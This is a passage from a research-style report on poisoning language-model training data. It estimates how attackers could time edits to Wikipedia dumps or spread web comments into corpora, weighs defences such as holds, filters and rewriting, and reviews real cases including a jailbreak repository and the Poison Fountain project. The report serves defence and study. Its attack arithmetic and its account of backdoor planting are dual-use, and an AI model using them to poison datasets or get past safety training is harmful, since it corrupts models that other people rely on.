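Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so an attacker can forecast the copying times more accurately.

A low estimate doesn't necessarily mean an edition is well defended. Where people edit rarely, the edit history shows only roughly when the dump copied each article, so the cautious method counts more attempts as failures. Carlini and colleagues explain the very low figures for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, this way. They had no usable data for German, Chinese, Czech or Tagalog.

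Poisoned text in these editions could also have more influence, because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both based on timing. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order. An attacker who doesn't know when the dump will reach an article has to keep his edit in place for the whole job to be sure of getting it in. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the protected share of articles is

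1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

which the paper reports as 89.5%. The change looks cheap, since the English dump already took nearly a day.

The formula uses a lifetime of 2.5 hours for every bad edit, but most last a few minutes and some last for days. If articles are copied in random order, an edit made at the start of the job and reverted *L* hours later has a chance of *L*/24 of getting into the dump, and an edit that lasts the full 24 hours is certain to get in. The table shows the results for the lifetimes that Carlini and colleagues measured, both with random order and with their second defence, a one-day hold.

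| Lifetime of the edit | Share of reverted edits | Chance of entering a randomly ordered dump | Chance of entering after a one-day hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 50% | Up to 0.3% | 0% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 15% | 0.3% to 2% | 0% |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 3% | 2% to 4% | 0% |
| 1 to 24 hours | 22% | 4% to 100% | 0% |
| More than 24 hours | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives an unprotected share of between 11% and 33% for random order, depending on how the lifetimes are distributed within each row. The protected share is therefore between 67% and 89%, which puts the paper's figure at or just above the top of that range. The 2.5-hour average is also hard to reconcile with the measured lifetimes. If 10% of bad edits last more than a day, they alone contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average.

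Which edits get through matters more than the exact total. Copying articles in a random order keeps out almost all of the crude vandalism that volunteers notice within minutes, but it does nothing about an edit that lasts a day. Attackers can choose which articles to edit, and Carlini and colleagues expect them to prefer quiet articles and languages with few moderators.

### Holding the copy for a day

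In the second defence, Wikimedia would hold each dump before release and apply only the reversions that trusted moderators made in the meantime. If it accepted changes from anyone, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete legitimate text from the dump.

On English Wikipedia, volunteers reverted 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues conclude that giving volunteers a day instead of five minutes to revert edits before they enter the dump would reduce vandalism in it by a factor of five. This assumes the attacker can edit five minutes before the copy, which is better timing than their own forecasts allowed. If the attacker edits an hour before, volunteers revert 68% of the edits before the copy. Holding edits for a day would then cut the surviving share from 32% to about 10%, so the attacker would need roughly three times as many edits to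 plant the same number of documents.

As the table shows, a one-day hold is better than a random order against edits that last less than a day, and neither alone helps against longer-lived ones. Using both would help a little more. An edit made at the start of the job and reverted 36 hours later would have a 50% chance of getting in, because the hold would catch it if the dump copied the article in the second half of the day.

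### What the reversion records leave out

Both calculations use only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so the 90% is a share of those edits and excludes bad edits that nobody noticed. An attacker whose changes look valid to human readers doesn't need to time them around a dump. He can add edits over months, and each dump will include all the edits he has made so far.

Wikimedia's data suggest that reversions can come very late. xcollazo counted 467 million revisions, in the whole history of all Wikimedia's wikis, that someone later undid by restoring a page to the exact text of an earlier version. xcollazo made the count to decide how far back a daily update should look for reversions, since at the time it looked back only 48 hours.

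| Time since the edit | Share of these revisions undone by then |
| --- | --- |
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These percentages can't replace the ones from Carlini and colleagues, because people also restore old versions for reasons unrelated to vandalism. The 30 wikis with the highest share of reversions in a later month were all editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary, and the share was at least 96% in each. Bulk changes by automated accounts are a more likely explanation than slow moderators. The count still gives a reason to doubt that one day is long enough for every wiki, because about 35% of the reverted revisions were undone in a later calendar month than the one in which they appeared. A dump at the start of the month could have included many of them even though nobody had timed them for it.

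A longer hold would catch more, but with diminishing returns. On these figures, extending the hold from two days to 30 would raise the share caught by 15 percentage points, and extending it from 30 days to a year would add another 16.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues released their paper. The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, but apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task in the foundation's public tracker, Phabricator, gives the aim as a service whose performance the foundation can guarantee.

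In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish the new exports and end the mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The dump due on 20 January never started, and users complained that nobody had warned them. By August, the foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* listed the new exports first and marked the older XML dumps as deprecated. But the engineers had no plan to remove the older file of current articles, which several users' programs depend on.

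Monthly dumps give an attacker half as many chances a year as twice-monthly dumps. Their dates are still predictable, and neither the task entries nor the downloads page describes a random order or a waiting period for review.

The old programs read the articles one after another. The new exports start from a table of every page's current revision, which Wikimedia updates daily, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* explains. The forecasting method from 2022 may therefore not work on the new exports, and the 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to them. Exporting the pages in random order would probably also help less, since it wouldn't change when their text entered the table.

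A hold, however, may have become easier. Wikimedia also keeps a second table, meant to contain a complete copy of every revision of every page, and publishes exports of that history. A developer could take each article as it stood on 1 June, then use the July export to remove the edits that trusted editors had reverted in the meantime. This would hold edits for a month without any change at Wikimedia, but the developer would have to decide which editors to trust and accept slightly older text.

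Such a hold would be only as reliable as the records it uses. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists open problems that include duplicate rows and the accuracy of the process that checks the table against the wikis. The new exports come with checksums, which users can use to detect changes made to a file after publication, but not poison that was already in an article when Wikimedia copied it.

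Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, publishes its own snapshots through its *Snapshot API*. Free copies come out on the first of each month, and paying customers can get updates as often as daily. The updates start at a fixed, published time, and the documentation describes no review period. According to the documentation, a snapshot may also contain a few deleted articles, which disappear from the next one. A planted article could therefore reach a developer even if Wikipedia's volunteers had deleted it before the copy.

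### Scores that predict reversion

Each article in an Enterprise snapshot has a revert-risk score, a model's estimate of how likely editors are to revert the latest revision. In the documentation's example, the latest revision of the article on squirrels has a score of 39%. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to accept the latest edit or wait for the next revision. The score replaced an older pair of scores in May 2024.

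The same announcement describes a field for new articles. Wikipedia keeps an article out of search engines for its first 90 days unless an experienced editor has checked it, and developers can use the field to keep such articles out of a dataset too. This sets a minimum dwell time of 90 days, with an exemption for reviewed pages. The field covers only new articles, so it would not have affected Pim's edit to the article on bicycle chains. Enterprise also supplies each editor's edit count and first edit date, which a developer could use in an account-age rule.

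Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that the signals are not filters or judgements of good and bad edits. Developers can load the snapshot and ignore the scores, in which case they get the same text as before.

It is unclear how well a filter based on the score would work. Wikimedia has worked out a threshold for each wiki that gives a false-positive rate of 15%, which would usually mean that the filter flags 15% of good edits. In that case, if 50 out of 1,000 edits were bad, it would flag about 143 good ones, and at least 74% of all flagged edits would be good. *Extension:ORES/AbuseFilter variables*, a page of documentation for Wikipedia's software, instead explains the rate as the share of flagged edits that are good, which would make the filter far more precise. The page also warns that the model may be biased against new users and people without accounts.

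Rejecting a good edit does less harm to a dataset than to a wiki, because the developer still has the article's previous version and can include the edit in a later dataset. Missing a bad edit is the bigger problem. The model estimates the chance that an edit will be reverted, so it may well give a low score to a planted sentence that editors would leave alone. The snapshot also includes a score for only the latest revision, and an article can contain bad text from an earlier one. To screen the whole article, a developer would need scores for those earlier revisions too.

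### Reviewing edits before readers see them

A hold admits any edit that nobody has reverted by the deadline. FlaggedRevs, an extension to Wikipedia's software, instead requires approval for edits by less-trusted users. Readers continue to see the last approved ("flagged") revision until someone has checked the new one for vandalism or obvious mistakes (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022, *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*). The foundation developed the system with its German chapter, and each language edition has its own installation and settings.

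If a dump included only flagged revisions, meaning those a reviewer has approved, a bad edit to an unwatched article would stay out until somebody reviewed it. Under a hold, the same edit would pass as soon as the time ran out. Good edits would also have to wait for review, so neglected articles would fall out of date. Frontrunning would no longer work for an untrusted user, since an edit made minutes before the copy would still be waiting for approval. However, a reviewer looking for vandalism could still approve a plausible planted sentence.

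FlaggedRevs controls which revisions readers see, but a dump may contain others. Wikimedia's new exports draw on a table of current revisions, and nothing in the table's description limits it to flagged ones. A dataset maker who wants this protection should check that the text comes from flagged revisions. Otherwise, the training set could include edits that ordinary readers never saw.

*Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) examines why Wikipedia's editors have also found FlaggedRevs hard to sustain. A wiki can show the newest revision by default and label it as unreviewed, but then vandalism is visible again and established users have less reason to review edits. FlaggedRevs also changes the routine of moderators who already use tools such as Huggle and Twinkle to find and revert vandalism after it appears.

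English Wikipedia uses a limited form of edit review called Pending Changes. Administrators can turn it on for a page that has attracted more vandalism than usual, and it then hides edits by new and unregistered users until someone reviews them. Some editors objected that this protects a page only after repeated vandalism. The objection is stronger for frontrunning, because an attacker needs only one edit per page and can choose pages that have never been vandalized.

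## Comment sections and forums across the web

Most websites have nothing like Wikipedia's volunteer patrols or public edit history, yet together they supply far more training text. Many let visitors comment below the site owner's articles. Graf and colleagues measured each factor in their formula for inclusion probability to estimate how often such a comment would reach a language model's training data. They call the method HALFLIFE.

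The assumed attacker is an ordinary web user who posts comments with automated software. He cannot see the training data or know which pages a developer will collect, so he compensates by posting in high volume, much as a propaganda campaign does with human readers. Pim, for example, might post "marmalade lighthouse" and his soup recipe on thousands of unrelated blogs, hoping that some of those pages end up in a corpus.

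### The estimate step by step

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive for the code that common comment systems leave in a page. They found it on 3.4% of the pages.

They replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with their own, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real sites because that could have harmed users. When they ran Resiliparse, the program Dolma 3's makers used to turn web pages into plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the output.

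The extracted pages then went through Dolma 3's rule-based filters, English-language check and quality classifier, whose passing score depends on the page's topic.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
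| It passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| It passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages. Multiplying all the paper's stage figures gives about 0.13%, but its introduction gives 0.15%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend mainly on the page around it. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

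### How many comments an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues estimate that planting 250 documents would take attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages. Their estimated inclusion probability of 0.13% implies about 190,000 attempts, but the range covers probabilities from 0.025% to 0.25%, which allows for the 0.13% being several times too high.

These figures overstate the work in one respect, because they count every page as an attempt, including the 96.6% with no comment section, which an attacker could skip. For a page that has comments, the chance of inclusion is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055), so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 comments. This is not far from the roughly 3,850 edits that the Wikipedia estimate implies, and comments have no one-day deadline.

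But Pim can't necessarily comment on every page that has comments, because the site may have closed the discussion or may require an account. In a separate count by platform, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, and 84,429 of them (23%) had forms that accepted comments without an account.

| Platform | Pages with comments | Forms open without an account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WordPress (blogs and general websites) | 317,640 | 66,541 |
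| Facebook Comments | 70,691 | 4,037 |
| Disqus (a comment service) | 4,984 | 236 |
| phpBB (forums) | 1,651 | 41 |
| vBulletin (forums) | 1,173 | 102 |

This count must come from a different sample than the 3.4%, because it includes twice as many pages with comments as the main scan had pages in total. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the 23% applies to the main sample, only 0.77% of pages accept comments from people without accounts. The inclusion probability then falls to 0.03%, and an attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages to get 250 inclusions, which is near the top of the published range. An attacker can also post on pages that require an account by registering one.

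The forum rows show that the estimate barely covers places like Pim's bicycle forum. The two forum programs account for less than 1% of the pages with comments, and nearly all of those forum pages require an account to post. An account-age rule could therefore apply to most forum posts, but not to comments on open blog forms, which don't require an account.

Moderation is a larger gap, because the simulated comments replaced real ones that had already passed any spam filter or moderator. The 4% chance therefore applies only to a comment that is published and stays up until the crawl. If sites blocked or removed nine out of ten planted comments before then, an attacker would need about 63,000 attempts instead of 6,300. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a stored page does not show a site's protections against automated posting. Their sample also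 included only crawled pages, whereas some of the pages an attacker chose would not be crawled.

The target of 250 is also doubtful because comments are short. A 37.5-word comment has about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain roughly 12,500 tokens, or 3% as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need thousands of comments in the corpus.

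### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.067% figure comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models trained on Dolma 3. It lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion.

The 0.13% is a share of the pages that enter the filters, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that come out, so a fairer comparison would use the finished corpus for both. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the finished web documents would contain text from a comment section, roughly 36 times Wikipedia's share. This strengthens the argument that comments are a larger opening for poisoning than Wikipedia.

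To reach the Wikipedia percentage, an attacker would have to alter every article. To reach the other, they would have to successfully post a comment on every page that has a comment section. Neither percentage therefore measures how much an attacker could actually plant.

HALFLIFE probably underestimates how much removing duplicate pages affects survival. This step made no difference in its test, but the test used pages from a single crawl. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, which often contain the same page many times. According to *Olmo 3*, removing duplicates cut the number of web documents by 75%, from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion.

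When several copies are nearly identical, the software keeps the one with the latest crawl date. This can help the defender if a blog's owner deletes Pim's comment and the crawler returns before the dataset's cutoff, because the clean copy may then replace the poisoned one. But if Pim comments just before the last crawl, his version may replace years of clean copies. The Dolma 3 team chose this rule for reasons unrelated to security, and it works against a minimum dwell time because it keeps the text that has been public for the least time.

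### Whether the estimate applies to other datasets

The 0.13% comes from one set of tools, and changing even the text extractor can change which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same web pages and applied the same filters to the results. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Among these extractors, Trafilatura is designed to keep varied material, including comments, while jusText targets full English sentences.

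Li and colleagues did not measure the survival of comments, so their results don't show whether another extractor would raise or lower the 0.13%, though they suggest the change could be large. The researchers also recommend combining the pages that survive under each extractor, which increased the amount of usable text by up to 71% without hurting benchmark scores. A developer who followed this advice would give every planted comment three chances to enter the training data instead of one.

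Commercial developers may also use their own crawlers and stricter filters, which outsiders can't inspect. HALFLIFE's English filter discards about 60% of the pages that reach it, so a dataset for another language would keep a different set. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate languages that have little text online.

### What planted comments did to models

A poisoned comment in a corpus matters only if training on it changes the model. To test this, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. These poisoned examples made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples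 of chat and safe behaviour.

The test gave a model two versions of an answer, identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and recorded which version the model assigned the higher probability. A model with no preference would choose the attacker's favourite about half the time. The table shows how far the poison raised this rate in the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies.

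| Poison's share of tokens | Rise before fine-tuning | Rise after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The effect is clear before fine-tuning, but what remains afterwards is small enough to need some caution. The test used only 20 new questions for each pair of companies, and the remaining effect did not grow steadily with the amount of poison. The clean models' scores also varied by about five points between sizes, more than the remaining effect. But the average score stayed above the clean model's for all 15 combinations of model size and poisoning rate, which would be surprising if no effect remained.

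Larger models kept less of the preference after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% rate, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, by contrast, grew stronger with size and became more reliable after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues, whose models had up to 7 billion parameters, still measured a planted preference after post-training. The decline may therefore depend on the fine-tuning recipe as much as on size.

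The results in the table come from poison written as a chat between a user and an assistant, which few people would post under a travel article. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without speaker labels. Before fine-tuning, the plain text worked almost as well, with a rise of 18.2 points in the largest model at the 0.1% rate. After fine-tuning, the effect was −0.3 points, so the most natural-looking comments left no measurable preference.

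These figures also help test whether the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the training data. At an assumed 50 tokens per planted text, the shares convert into rough counts that can be compared across models trained on very different amounts of data.

| Model size (parameters) | Poison's share of tokens | Planted texts, roughly | Rise before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
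| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,200 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 5,700 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 57,000 | 17.6 points |

The larger model's corpus was 11 times the size of the smaller one's, yet similar numbers of planted texts had similar effects. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. However, the models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

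However, the counts are much higher than 250. Even the lowest rate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model amounts to about 10,000 planted texts. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many, or publish about 260,000 comments on pages known to have comment sections. The inclusion estimate and the training test therefore describe attacks of very different sizes.

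A more basic limit is that the training test planted a preference, not a backdoor. Graf and colleagues never trained a model on comments containing a trigger, so they did not show the full route from a blog comment to a backdoor in a finished model.

### What quality filters catch

Filters work better against poisoned text that reads badly. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models give a secret response to a secret prompt by adding training texts that contained neither. They did this so that a dataset's owner could find out whether someone had trained on it. They optimised the texts so that training on them would push the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. The method needed less than 0.005% of the training tokens in models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

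The poisoned texts were strings of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier from NVIDIA on them, and it rated every one as low quality. They suggest a perplexity filter as a second defence, but report the poison's average perplexity (8.6) without a figure for ordinary text, so it is hard to judge how well the filter would separate the two.

This is good evidence against one kind of poison, but it doesn't carry over well to comments, because a page-level classifier scores a comment together with the article above it. Fluent comments are even harder to filter. According to *Olmo 3*, the examples of good text used to train Dolma 3's quality classifier were chats with assistants, instructions with responses, and forum questions with long answers. There is little reason to expect such a classifier to mark down a well-written question about leek soup followed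 by a helpful reply.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers rewrite text before training, which changes the exact wording that a trigger usually depends on. Graf and colleagues tested this on roughly 250 to 300 poisoned pages for each of four attacks, using a model to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The pages had all already passed the filters.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival rate |
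| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger followed by random characters | Both | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger with a harmful answer | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore far more effective against triggers than against opinions. If only 6.7% of triggers survive, an attacker needs about 15 times as many comments. On the 0.13% estimate, the attacker would then have to attempt around 2.8 million pages to get 250 inclusions. The gibberish backdoor used in the 250-document experiments is the kind that rewriting almost eliminated.

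The trigger in this test was a short nonsense string, and the alternatives the researchers tried survived no more often. A rule written as an ordinary statement of fact, like the declarations in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, resembles the company claims more closely and might survive at a similar rate, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, trained models on rewritten data, but only in fine-tuning. They used five known backdoor attacks on four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request containing the trigger.

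Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this to 41.0%. The best method reduced it to 30.7% by giving the rewriting model three similar, harmless examples alongside each text and telling it to remove malicious content. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, assuming that such examples are more probable when the rewriter is in a "benign" state than in a "malicious" one. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

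They then tried poison without triggers, adding 100 harmful examples to 4,900 harmless ones. On a standard test of harmful requests, the poisoned models averaged 69% compliance. Paraphrasing lowered this only to 62%, while the method with harmless examples lowered it to 31%. The paraphrasing result agrees with the survival rates above, since harmful content can keep its meaning when reworded.

These results may overstate how well rewriting works against harmless-looking poison, such as Pim's leek soup. The poison tested was openly harmful, so the rewriting model could recognise it when instructed to remove malicious content. The results may also understate how well rewriting works when poison is scarce. Half of each backdoor training set was poisoned, a far higher share than an outsider could reach in pretraining. With less poison to start with, the same method might leave too few working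 examples to create the backdoor.

Rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5% in one fine-tuning test, from 4.7 minutes to 6.5. That is weak evidence of how much compute it would take to rewrite trillions of tokens for pretraining. Rewriting also doesn't stop every attack on fine-tuning data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference survived even when another model had paraphrased every example.

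### Proposed changes to how developers collect pages

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to data collection but tested none of them. One is to remove comments before extraction or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. In their platform count, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a tool that reliably recognised WordPress comment sections would address much of the problem. This approach would help less with forums, where visitors wrote nearly everything on the page and removing their text would leave only the headings.

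Developers would have to make this change at the extraction stage, while the page's code still shows where the article ends and the comments begin. Many start with text that has already been extracted, so they would have to go back to the original pages. Li and colleagues note that the makers of several well-known datasets used text that Common Crawl had extracted, and *Olmo 3* describes reusing another project's extracted text where it was available.

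Another proposal is to flag or down-weight pages with comment forms that anyone can use without an account. Based on the figures above, even dropping all of these pages would remove less than 1% of the crawl. Down-weighting them is weaker than dropping them, since an attacker can compensate by using automated software to post more. The proposal would also miss sites that require an account but let anyone open one.

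The last proposal, comparing successive crawls of the same page, would enforce a minimum dwell time if a developer accepted only comments that appear in both copies. Those copies already exist for pages that have been crawled repeatedly, but a pipeline like Dolma 3's would have to compare them before deduplication discards the older ones. The rule would delay legitimate comments as well as planted ones, and it could not check a page that appears in only one crawl. It also would not stop a planted comment on an abandoned blog, where Pim's recipe could remain through any number of crawls because nobody would delete it.

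## Planted text found outside the laboratory

People have also planted text on the real web, some with the stated aim of damaging AI models. Showing that such text poisoned a model requires evidence that somebody posted it, that it entered a training corpus, and that training on it changed the model's behavior. In the cases reported so far, the posting is well documented, but the evidence for the other two steps is much weaker.

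### The jailbreak repository

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator collects jailbreaks for many models in a public GitHub repository. In early 2025, reports described short prompts that drew on this material and made two Chinese models drop their restrictions. The reports explained the effect differently.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek's R1 model had trained on the repository. Their post appeared on the site of 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems. They say the prompt worked without a live internet connection, and that this result fits a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

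The Stack, a technology news site, described a similar trick with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which produced obscene song lyrics. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions that Pliny had left on the web months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection, but said it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the repository itself.

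The two accounts concern different models, so both could be right. But the claim that R1 picked up the planted text in training rests entirely on how the model behaved. The 0din post gives no number of attempts, no comparison prompts and no record of R1's training data, and the confirmation it lists is Figueroa's own post on X. One of the 0din post's two authors also owns the repository. The prompt was also worded as a research task, which would encourage a model with a search tool to search.

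Turning search off would rule out the possibility that R1 retrieved the planted text from the web while answering, but not other explanations. R1's training data might have included news articles and social media posts about Pliny, or the prompt might be an ordinary jailbreak that works with any name in it. DeepSeek has published R1's weights (the model's learned parameters), so outsiders with enough hardware could run several tests that would be more informative than turning search off.

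| Test | Result that would point to training on the repository |
| --- | --- |
| Run the model on computers with no network connection | The prompt still works |
| Replace Pliny's name with an invented one | The prompt stops working |
| Try a similar model whose training data ended before the repository existed | The prompt fails |
| Supply the opening of a distinctive passage from the repository | The model continues it accurately |

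Even if R1 passed all four, it could have learned from copies of the repository on other sites. DeepSeek's record of the files it trained on would be better evidence. The best test of causation would be to train the same model without the repository's files, which hardly anyone but the developer could afford.

A minimum account age or dwell time would probably not have kept this text out. Pliny already had a large following and said the text had been public for months. A repository's owner decides what stays in it, so a waiting period achieves little unless GitHub intervenes. A dataset maker who wanted to exclude the jailbreaks would have had to block the repository by name.

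### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a protest project that supplies faulty training data. Website owners hide links to the data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The organisers say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but Futurism offers no other source for this.

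The project has its own Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, which is easy to confuse with the much larger r/poisonai. Members of r/poisonai post absurd invented news for AI systems to repeat. Tom's Guide reports that r/poisonai began in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers (*DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*). AdNews reports that it had 46,000 followers by August (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). Neither outlet connects r/poisonai to Poison Fountain.

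The best-known success of r/poisonai came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes this to poisoned "training or input data".

The false answer seems to have come from live search rather than from a model trained on the posts. DuckDuckGo's feature cited Reddit as its source. The invented death was dated 7 June and the OECD entry 25 June, which leaves very little time to train a model on the posts and release it. The feature also later stopped giving the false answer, which would not require retraining if the answer came from search results.

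Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who invented a ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. People have described this case as training-data poisoning, but the timing suggests that the chatbots found the page through a search tool, which can pick up a new page much faster than developers retrain their models.

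The posts on r/poisonai could still enter a training corpus, and a minimum dwell time might not stop them. Reddit's spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the community because it is clearly satire. The members also want the posts to stay up, so holding the text for a year would have the same result as holding it for a day.

### How much protest text crawlers collected

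Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for the output of Poison Fountain and similar tools in public archives. They searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, using keywords and a language model to find posts about concrete actions against AI. Of the 3,312 they found, only 151 (4.6%) were about data poisoning. Many more were about tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which artists use to alter images before posting them.

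The 4.6% figure is a poor measure of the movement's size, because r/poisonai was not one of the 25 communities and the search missed most actions that didn't name a tool. The study is more informative about r/PoisonFountain, which had 306 posts by mid-June. The developer wrote 54% of the posts with a known author, so the community looks more like one developer's project with an audience than a mass campaign.

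In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. In 68% of those, three readers agreed that the text contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic.

They then searched six monthly Common Crawl archives, from January to June 2026, for eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as sources of such material. Some of these addresses host tarpits, programs that waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless series of generated pages.

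| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain's own server | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A tarpit that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

Common Crawl also contained 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. The researchers left these out of the table's count because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites.

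The tools' developers ran all three captured sources. Poison Fountain depends on other people passing its output through their own websites, but the search covered only one such site, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The 14 documents are therefore a minimum. Any others would be hard to find by searching for their wording, because the service writes a new document for each request. None of the errors that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared twice in the 2,000 responses.

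This variety makes the text hard to trace but also unsuitable for planting a backdoor, because the errors share no trigger. The 250-document result therefore doesn't apply, although people often cite it in discussions of such projects. The organisers want to make models worse in general, so their text would have to compete with all the correct code and text on the same subjects. Nobody knows how much poisoned text this would take, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* did not train any models to measure it.

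The study's strongest evidence that planted text reached a training corpus is a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, the corpus that Hu and colleagues used in their agent experiments. FineWeb draws on Common Crawl up to June 2025. The researchers scanned two of the crawls behind it, which together supplied more than 443 million FineWeb documents. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which was in FineWeb. The FineWeb copy's timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second, so it came from the same visit.

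That page is meaningless text with no trigger, and one page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model. But it shows that automatically generated junk can get all the way from a crawl into a released corpus. Filters had presumably removed most of the other 35, though the study found that a public code-filtering pipeline passed Poison Fountain's code almost as often as real code.

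FineWeb contains no Poison Fountain text from the service's public launch, because its last crawl came before that launch. For newer corpora, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest treating the addresses that communities disclose as a warning sign. A developer could easily block Poison Fountain's own server this way, but that would do little about the websites that pass on its output, because crawlers fetch the text from those websites' addresses.

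### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

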